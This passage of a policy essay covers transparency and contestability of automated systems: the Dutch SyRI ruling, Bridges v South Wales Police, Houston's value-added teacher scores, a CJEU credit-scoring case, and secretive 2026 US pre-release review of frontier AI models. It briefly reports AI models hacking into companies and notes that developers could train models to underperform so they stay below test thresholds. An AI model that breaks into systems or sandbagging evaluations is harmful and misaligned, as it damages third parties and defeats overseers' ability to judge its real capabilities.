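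Opponents could also have sued, as others had over SyRI, the national government's system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Civil society groups and two individuals brought that case, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. The government argued that the law contained enough safeguards. In February 2020 the judges ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* explains. They found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" because the state had disclosed too little for the court to check how the system worked. They therefore did not need proof that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. The legislation lost its binding effect, and the government did not appeal,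 according to Privacy First, a group that campaigned against the system.

Smart Check would have been harder to attack on that ground. Amsterdam had documented the model, tested it and given it to reporters. This openness gave critics better evidence, but it also meant a court could have examined the model. Opponents would have had to rely more on proportionality, where good pilot results would also have helped the city.

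The Participation Council never advised on another model. The elected council abolished it on 24 January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink stopped the pilot. The municipality's stated reason was an evaluation that had found the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check.

A successor followed a year later. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the city must give the new advisory council adequate information in good time and explicitly weigh its advice. This reflects a national law that requires municipalities to let people affected by welfare policy advise on proposals at an early stage. City staff will explain policy questions to the members and write up their advice the way the members want, but the rules do not give members a right to an independent expert. The council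 has six weeks to answer a request, with one possible four-week extension, and the city may ignore late advice. To make room for new people, the rules bar former members of the Participation Council from joining.

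## Vendor secrecy in South Wales policing and Houston schools

Amsterdam could give Smart Check to reporters because its own staff had built it. South Wales Police and Houston's school district bought software from companies that kept the details secret, so neither could disclose much about how it worked. When people sued, the courts treated the secrecy as the buyer's responsibility and did not order the vendors to reveal anything.

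### Facial recognition in Cardiff

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times at large public events. Cameras on a van or pole filmed everyone who came within range. The software, NEC's NeoFace Watch, turned each face into a set of measurements and compared it with a watchlist, typically of 400 to 800 people. If the similarity score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. The system deleted unmatched faces immediately. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, nearly all of people it had no interest in.

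The force announced each deployment on social media, put up notices about 100 metres from the cameras and handed out cards. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said he was within ten feet of the van on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 before he had any warning. Shoppers who did see a notice could take another street, but they had no say in whether the police should use the cameras there.

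Bridges sued with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. He lost in 2019, but in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds. The court found that the force's rules breached the right to private life because they gave officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras.

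That finding also decided his complaint about the data protection impact assessment, a legally required study of the risks to people's rights. The judges thought some criticisms of it unfair, because the force had explained how the system worked, acknowledged that people might find it intrusive and stated that it meant to scan as many faces as possible. But the force had concluded that the deployments would respect private life, so it did not properly assess the risks from the officers' wide discretion or plan how to reduce them. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, also objected that the assessment ignored racial and gender bias, but the judges left that point aside because it fell outside this ground of appeal.

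### The duty to check for bias

The issue of bias came up under a different law, which requires British public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, both before they adopt a policy and while they carry it out. Bridges argued that the force had never properly checked whether NeoFace was biased, though he did not claim that it was. The force's only equality assessment, from April 2017, had raised no concerns and led to no further study.

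Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence that such software can make more mistakes about groups that are poorly represented in its training photographs. He said that checking for this would require knowing at least how many men and women, and how many people of each race, were in the training data. The force did not know these numbers. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, replied that the precise makeup, scale and sources of the data were commercially sensitive. He would say only that the photographs showed roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Jain answered that this was not enough to rule out bias.

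A constable from the force had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and had seen no sign of bias. Of the alerts about women, 82% were false, compared with 66% of those about men, but he noted that a number of the women's false alerts involved two people on the watchlists with unusually generic faces. White north Europeans accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones.

The judges found this insufficient because the constable did not know who had walked past without setting off an alert. His percentages imply that about three of the false alerts concerned people from other ethnic groups. That is low if those groups made up 10% of the crowd, but if they made up 0.5%, the software had wrongly flagged them nearly three times as often as expected from their share of the crowd. The force could not find out what their share was because it had deleted the unmatched faces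 to protect people's privacy.

The lower court had relied on the lack of evidence that NeoFace was biased. The Court of Appeal replied that this put "the cart before the horse", since the duty exists to make authorities look for such evidence. It also held that having an officer check every alert was not enough, because people misidentify strangers too. The judges accepted that NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but said the force could not delegate its duty to NEC and had to satisfy itself about bias "either directly or by way of independent verification". They added that the duty also applies to trials, and may matter even more then. French employers, by contrast, have often argued that they don't have to consult works councils about pilots.

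The ruling left open kinds of proof other than access to training data. A tester can run the software on photographs of known people and count its mistakes for each group without learning how the vendor trained it. These counts are arguably better evidence than the training data, since a balanced set of training photographs does not guarantee equal error rates.

South Wales Police paused its deployments after the ruling. It and London's Metropolitan Police then had the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, test NEC's algorithm. The laboratory's results, published in 2023, showed no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6, but at lower thresholds the software wrongly flagged more Black people. A finding of no significant difference therefore applies only to the threshold tested, and police forces can usually change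 the threshold themselves.

### Police use in 2026

Facial recognition has since become a routine police tool. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) cites 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in about six months, and that the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

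The same announcement, on 4 November, promised a law requiring police technology to pass rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The law would also let a new watchdog ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. The Home Office said independent testers had already examined the algorithm in the vans it funds. Testing every such tool would go well beyond what South Wales Police did in 2017. But the public consultation on the law opened in December 2025, almost eight years after the van parked in Cardiff.

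William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. As of 17 November, the government had not put the bill before Parliament. In its consultation response, Liberty complained of "disturbing revelations about racial bias in the system" and of children on watchlists. The data protection regulator has also pressed forces to follow its recommendations on managing the data (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, 2026).

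### Scores that no teacher could recompute

From 2011, the Houston school district judged teachers partly on "value added", an estimate of how much each had improved students' results in standardised tests. For several years this estimate made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The company SAS calculated the scores with secret software, and a federal judge described the method in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

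SAS compared the average growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average for that grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Any result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. Suppose a teacher's students gained three points less than average. A standard error of 1.4 would give her a result of −2.14 and put her in the lowest category, while a standard error of 1.6 would give her −1.88 and put her in a higher one. SAS calculated both the difference and the standard error, and the teacher couldn't check either.

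Teachers could lose their jobs over the result. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in each of three school years it removed between a fifth and a quarter of them.

The teachers received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports, and a list of the students linked to them, which showed the share of each student's teaching they had provided. A teacher could use the list to spot a student she had never taught. But to recompute her score, she would have needed SAS's equations and code, along with test results for all her students and for the students across Texas with whom SAS compared them. SAS did not give the code to the teachers or the district, and the district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce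 the scores.

Finding a mistake would not have helped teachers much either. The district told them that it could not promptly correct a single score, because it would have to pay for the whole analysis again and the new run might change everyone else's score. This "house-of-cards fragility" troubled Judge Stephen Smith. If an error in one teacher's data could change every score, a teacher could not be sure her own was right without checking the data behind all of them.

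### The due process ruling

The teachers' union and a group of individual teachers sued in 2014. Their suit was one of more than a dozen such cases that unions brought around that time, according to *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017). The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process, and most of the teachers had a legally protected property interest in their jobs. Because they wanted an injunction rather than damages, they only had to show a realistic threat of dismissal. They could therefore challenge the policy without waiting for the district to fire them, although by then the district had used the scores for years.

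Texas law already gave a teacher facing dismissal a hearing, a representative and the right to cross-examine witnesses. In May 2017 Smith ruled that these rights could be inadequate if she had no way to check her score. He relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. They had been able to question the laboratory's director, but could not get a second test because their urine samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods could not substitute for a second test. Smith thought the teachers' argument was even stronger in one respect, since drug tests are routine and widely accepted, while experts still disputed value-added scores.

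The district objected that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. The proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

The teachers' victory was narrow. Smith had only refused to dismiss the claim before trial, and he rejected their other arguments, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. One of their own experts had conceded that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had run the right data through its own formula without mistakes, so the ruling didn't help a teacher whose score was calculated correctly but measured her teaching badly.

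The parties settled that October. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss a teacher over a value-added score that she could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to set up a panel of managers and teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so the settlement mainly limits how it can use such scores in the future. It can bring them back if it finds a vendor willing to let teachers check them.

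### Being told the factors and checking the result

An explanation tells a person which facts about her the system used and how they affected the result. Verification lets her, or someone acting for her, check whether the organisation used those facts in that way and made no mistakes. Houston's teachers had a reasonable explanation but could not verify it. A credit dispute in Vienna shows how badly an explanation can mislead someone who cannot verify it.

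A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court documents, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. It told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good, so this could hardly have been the assessment that led to the refusal.

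An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had told CK too little, but she then had to go to court again to get the ruling enforced. The Vienna court hearing this second case appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert listed the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

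The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required that much. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the company cannot withhold it on the grounds that its system is complicated.

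A company can explain its reasons without disclosing the full algorithm. A formula alone is not a sufficient explanation, because most people could not understand from it how the company had used their data. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer.

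That is useful, but CK would still have to trust the company, which can choose which "what if" explanation to give her, as Huang and Grote warned. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one it used, but it did not entitle every applicant to the information on the expert's list.

The ruling is firmer on secrecy. Austrian law had generally denied people access to this information when disclosure would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's need to understand and challenge the decision. The authority or court can then order disclosure of all, some or none of the protected details, but the applicant should still receive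 some information.

Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should submit their secrets, and more work for regulators. The main limitation for people who want to oppose a system before its launch is that this right of access arises from a decision already made about one person. The GDPR also requires companies to provide information about the logic of automated decisions when they collect someone's data, which can be before any decision is made, but that person gets no say in whether the company uses the system.

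### Copying and gaming

Vendors have good reasons to keep some things secret, and one is to prevent copying. If SAS had to send its code to every Houston teacher who asked, a competitor would probably soon have it too. Roberts told the court that NEC had spent considerable effort and money to assemble a representative set of photographs. A company that expects competitors to copy such work may not invest in it, or may refuse to sell to public bodies.

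The other reason for secrecy is to prevent gaming, which means changing the facts a system uses without changing what it is supposed to measure. If a lender revealed that two years at one address were enough, some applicants who had recently moved would give their old address. Canada's immigration department kept its rules for routine work permits secret to protect the immigration system. AI developers also cite security when they redact reports on frontier models.

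How much weight these arguments deserve depends on what information would be disclosed. Applicants cannot change their date of birth to get a better credit score. Knowing how many women were in NEC's training data would not help a wanted man avoid a camera or a competitor rebuild NeoFace. The risk of gaming is a better argument against the "what if" explanations that the Court of Justice recommended than against verification, because an expert can check a calculation in private without telling applicants how to beat the system.

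Privacy is also an obstacle. Houston's teachers needed the results of other teachers' students, and CK's expert wanted other people's credit scores. Even a vendor with no secrets to protect could not simply have handed these over.

### Ways to check a secret system

Both arguments are mainly about publication, and there are ways to examine a system without publishing its details.

| Method | What an affected person can establish | What she still cannot establish |
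|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that guarantee access | Which version the buyer used, and whether it gives the same result again | Anything the contract leaves out |
| Confidential access for an expert | Whether the vendor calculated her score correctly | The details, which the expert may not repeat to her |
| Independent testing | How often the system is wrong, and about which groups | Whether it was wrong about her |
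| Review by a judge or regulator | Whether the claim of secrecy is justified | Whatever the judge or regulator decides to withhold |

A judge can compel a vendor's customer to answer questions, but usually only after a dispute has begun. The judge may also lack the skill to assess the material the customer provides. The Vienna court, for example, needed an expert to decide what information CK should receive.

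Confidential access is the best remedy for a disputed score. German works councils' experts already work under a duty of secrecy. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets courts restrict documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Similar terms could have protected SAS's trade secrets. But Houston's experience suggests that the expert needs the data and a working copy of the system as well as the code. Even then, the teacher has to trust the expert's conclusion.

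For someone who opposes a system as a whole, published tests are more useful. A resident of Cardiff who knew that the software wrongly flagged more Black people at low thresholds could demand a higher threshold, or argue that the police should not use the software at all. She could do this without any trade secrets, but she would need to know who ran the test, at what setting and on which version, since NEC typically releases a new version of its algorithm every year.

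Contracts can secure both kinds of access before anyone uses the system. Landau and colleagues recommend that US agencies require vendors to make their systems contestable and forbid them from using trade secrecy to obstruct a challenge. They also want agencies to keep records of each version so that they can reproduce a disputed decision from the same data. Some vendors may charge more or decline to bid, but an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs. Houston's school district signed without securing access, so when the teachers sued and asked for the code, the district said it did not have it.

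## The 2026 US review of frontier models before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies build other products on such models, so the tool that scores the call centre's workers might run on one. If it does, the workers have no contract with the model's developer and may not know which model the tool uses, whereas South Wales Police could have demanded test results from its vendor before signing a contract. In 2026 the US government started a new system for examining frontier models before their release, but it has told the public very little about how the system works or what the examinations have found.

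### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It outlines three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
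2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe them instead as the period before public release. The order does not provide for a public report or a comment period. Its tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that gives workers lower scores for strong accents could pass without anyone checking for this.

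Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a resident could not rely on it to challenge a careless review. But section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them within two weeks.

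According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks.

### Two interventions in June

In April the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. The company first gave access only to selected organisations, which used the model to look for security weaknesses, and later released a public version with more safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to PBS, Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user. This was presumably because it could not reliably tell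 foreign users from Americans.

Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that this was the first known case of the government essentially telling a leading AI company that its models were unsafe for the public. Officials then worked with Anthropic to improve security before the models became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

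Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, postponed the general release of GPT-5.6, which it had planned for 26 June. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that on 8 July the press reported a "green light" from the administration. OpenAI released the model to everyone the next day, 13 days after the limited release began.

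The public learned of the GPT-5.6 review because OpenAI explained the delay. The framework was not ready until August, so outsiders had no finished rules for judging what officials did in those 13 days.

Critics on the left and right dispute that the arrangement is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes it as licensing in all but name, although it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls it involuntary preapproval. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme with no basis in statute. That may be true of a formal scheme, but a company that fears a shutdown like Anthropic's may do what officials ask without a formal order, leaving courts little to block.

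### The framework that only participants have seen

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went through it at a meeting in Washington the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would see the details. The order does not require the government to publish them.

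Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported an exemption for cheaper models that developers release openly. The White House had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It appears to have remained unpublished since.

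Developers can have good reasons to keep a model's test results confidential, but the missing document also contains the review procedure. Haringey residents received an incomplete account of the council's plan, whereas someone who wants to object to a model's release doesn't know at what stage officials might listen, or whether they have to review the model at all.

### CAISI and its publications

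The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the government. Its name has changed since Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST says the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

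In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the reason given was officials' growing worry that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The article adds that CAISI would continue its tests internally. Members of Congress also relied on press reports. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the reported ban.

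If the instruction was as broad as reported, it either did not last or had exceptions. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes later work on three Chinese models: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the last jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) when it was released, but that it lagged behind the US frontier.

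The list includes no assessment of a US model after June, but the centre rarely published such assessments before then either. The latest listed is from December 2024, when the centre's predecessor and the UK institute published joint pre-deployment tests of OpenAI's o1. Even that report came out about two weeks after the model's release.

The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders and its independence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and that in May the Commerce Department deleted a description of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website. The next director resigned in July. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the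 president's science and cyber advisers. If officials that close to the president decide what to publish, a critical report on an American model may be less likely.

### What developers must publish

Most of what the public learns comes from the developers. They describe a model's tests, limits and safeguards in a report called a system card, which they usually publish on the day of release but sometimes later. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first released the model in March 2025.

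California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report before or at the same time as they deploy a model. If a developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the report must include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers above that threshold must also publish a safety framework explaining how they manage such risks.

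SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation. On a natural reading, a limited preview counts if the partners actually use the model. The developer would then have to publish the report when the preview starts. For a release like GPT-5.6's, that would give the public nearly two weeks to read it before general access. This is about half the notice the call-centre workers got, although by the time the report appears, the developer has built the model and some companies are already using it.

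Two more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028.

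The European Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign the safety chapter promise to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models before putting it on the market. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce serious large-scale risks.

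| Rule | What reaches the public | What goes to officials |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Whatever the developer chooses to include | Nothing by itself |
| SB 53 | Safety frameworks, and a report by the day of deployment, with redactions allowed | Incident reports within 15 days, and summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of models |
| RAISE Act | Safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours |
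| SB 315 | Much the same as in New York and California | Much the same, with independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Full model reports before the model reaches the market |

California exempts the incident reports it receives from disclosure under its public records law. The state laws also focus on catastrophes. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer can comply without testing how its model treats benefit claimants or job applicants. Someone who wants to contest the use of a model in a welfare office will learn more from a good local assessment than from any of these documents.

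### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, using internal data the company had given it access to. It concluded that on well-specified tasks the models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

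METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers. Like Houston's teachers, readers therefore have an explanation they cannot verify. METR did tell them, however, that the missing evidence was among the best.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the reason for the cuts. If rapid progress in AI is dangerous, a company worried about safety would want to avoid helping every laboratory speed up, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead over competitors would cut the same pages. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe and justify the redactions in the documents they publish under it, and to keep the full versions for five years.

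The assessment was still useful. METR separately found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which readers could not have learned from the report alone. A few days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it said it based this on expectations about future models rather than on what it had observed. But METR was studying the pace of research inside a company, so nobody could have used its findings to contest the release of a particular model.

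The White House now wants more outside review. In late September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings.

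The administration's AI task force met the signatories in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The signatories agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The agreement doesn't guarantee even as much disclosure as METR's redacted report, so an auditor who finds a serious problem may be able to tell only the client.

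### Six questions about the federal review

The answers depend heavily on who is asking.

| Question | Government | Public |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer or the government disclose? | The model itself, for testing | The developer's own reports, but not the framework or the federal test results |
| When? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Usually on release day |
| Who received it? | Federal agencies | Anyone who looks for it |
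| What expert help did they have? | Specialists at the NSA and CAISI | None provided; outside evaluators need the developer's permission to see internal data |
| Did anyone have to reply? | The order does not require developers to reply | No |
| Could they delay or stop the release? | In practice, yes | No |

The campaigners at Iver could challenge a formal approval and check its published reasons for mistakes. The administration denies that it licenses models, so a "green light" for GPT-5.6 is not a formal permit that would come with reasons or a deadline for objections. A review that officials call voluntary may therefore be harder for outsiders to contest than open licensing.

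Members of the public have some say over testing methods, because the testing centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. A biologist could comment to argue for a better test, but could not use the process to find out how an unreleased model scored.

### The security case for secrecy

A model that can find weaknesses in software can help whoever uses it first. Suppose federal testers discover that a new model can break into a program used by rural hospitals. Publishing this before the hospitals have installed a fix would tell criminals which program to attack and which model to use. The order therefore pairs early access for trusted partners with a clearinghouse that coordinates repairs. Such break-ins have already happened. Forlini reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another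 company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed three such incidents of its own.

Secrecy also protects the tests. If developers knew the exact tasks, they could train a model to do well on them, or to do badly enough to stay below the threshold. Officials would then learn little about the model's real abilities and would have to build new tests. By contrast, Houston's teachers could reasonably demand the formula behind their scores, and publishing it would not have changed how well they had taught.

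Developers may also share more if their answers are kept confidential. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests. Because the scheme is voluntary, a company that expected leaks would have good reason to stay out. Foreign governments would also like to read the answers, and the Service warns that collecting such details in federal systems makes those systems a target.

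Even some critics of the reported publication ban accept much of this. In a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Republican Senator Ted Budd supports the NSA's role and acknowledges the risk that adversaries will steal technology. He asks only that CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers and companies build on it.

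The argument for secrecy is strong for unfixed weaknesses, test questions and details that would help someone copy a model. It is much weaker for the framework's procedure, because an attacker gains little from knowing how long a review lasts, who chooses the trusted partners or how a developer can object to a decision. The government has also shown that it can publish a warning about dangerous abilities. In a joint assessment with the UK, it said that Kimi K3's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". Officials could reply that anyone can already download that model, so buyers need the warning and there is less to protect. But buyers' need for a warning would also be a reason to publish something about an American model once it is on sale.

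### Complaints from developers, customers and the public

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI cooperated over GPT-5.6 but did not want such government access to become "the long-term default". A developer in its position can prepare a launch for months without knowing whether officials will ask for a delay. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition from both left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. A start-up that has not read the rules is at a further disadvantage because it cannot design its model or schedule around them, while the largest companies can.

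The choice of trusted partners also gives some customers an advantage over others. A bank with early access can repair its systems weeks before a competitor knows its own need repair. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party a new model before an election while withholding it from the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without a published list of partners or criteria for choosing them, outsiders would struggle to notice if it did. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

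The June shutdown was the clearest warning for customers further down the chain. If the call centre's vendor had built its scoring tool on Fable 5, the tool would have stopped working when Anthropic cut off its users. The workers might have welcomed that, but a hospital or benefits office that lost a tool this way could be in serious trouble. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. Executive Order 14409 has no such requirement, and the vendor cannot estimate the likelihood of another interruption from the framework because it cannot read it.

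The public has a more basic complaint, which is that the rules are secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" are no way to govern a technology he considers the world's most important. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that, judging from the leaks, the framework does not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety. Supporters of the review might answer that it deals with hacking because that was the urgent danger, and that other laws cover discrimination and jobs. They may be right, but people outside the process cannot check what the framework covers.

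## Applying these disclosure duties to frontier models

In 2026 developers, researchers and members of Congress proposed several plans for reviewing frontier models before release. They disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release, but none of the main plans would give a hospital, a trade union or a group of residents the right to object to a particular model before it comes out. Duties based on consultation, employment and environmental law could give them that right, though most would need adapting to a product that millions of people use for purposes nobody has listed.

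### What the 2026 plans would disclose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes mandatory federal testing of the most capable models, once CAISI, the government's testing centre, has the staff and equipment. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but the proposal sets no date for this, so the public might not see them until after the release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

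In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's blueprint of the same name, Khan (2026) argues that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not a gatekeeper. The deadline rule makes this worse, because the testing requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan also objects that the developer would write the report and decide what to leave out. She wants an adjudicator to settle disputed redactions and a regulator to hold a confidential copy of the full text. She also points out that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses.

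Anthropic (2026) published its plan, the Advanced AI Framework, eight days after OpenAI's. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Under the framework, a developer would publish a system card for each model that was materially more capable or less protected than its earlier ones, and a report on its overall risks every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted versions, examine the models, question the developer, and publish a review that included an assessment of the redactions.

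Under Anthropic's plan, someone who reads only the public material should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. This demanding standard, like the EU's definition of information for workers' representatives, depends on what readers can do with the material.

Anthropic also wants a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and it offers a range of options. Under one, a government agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first.

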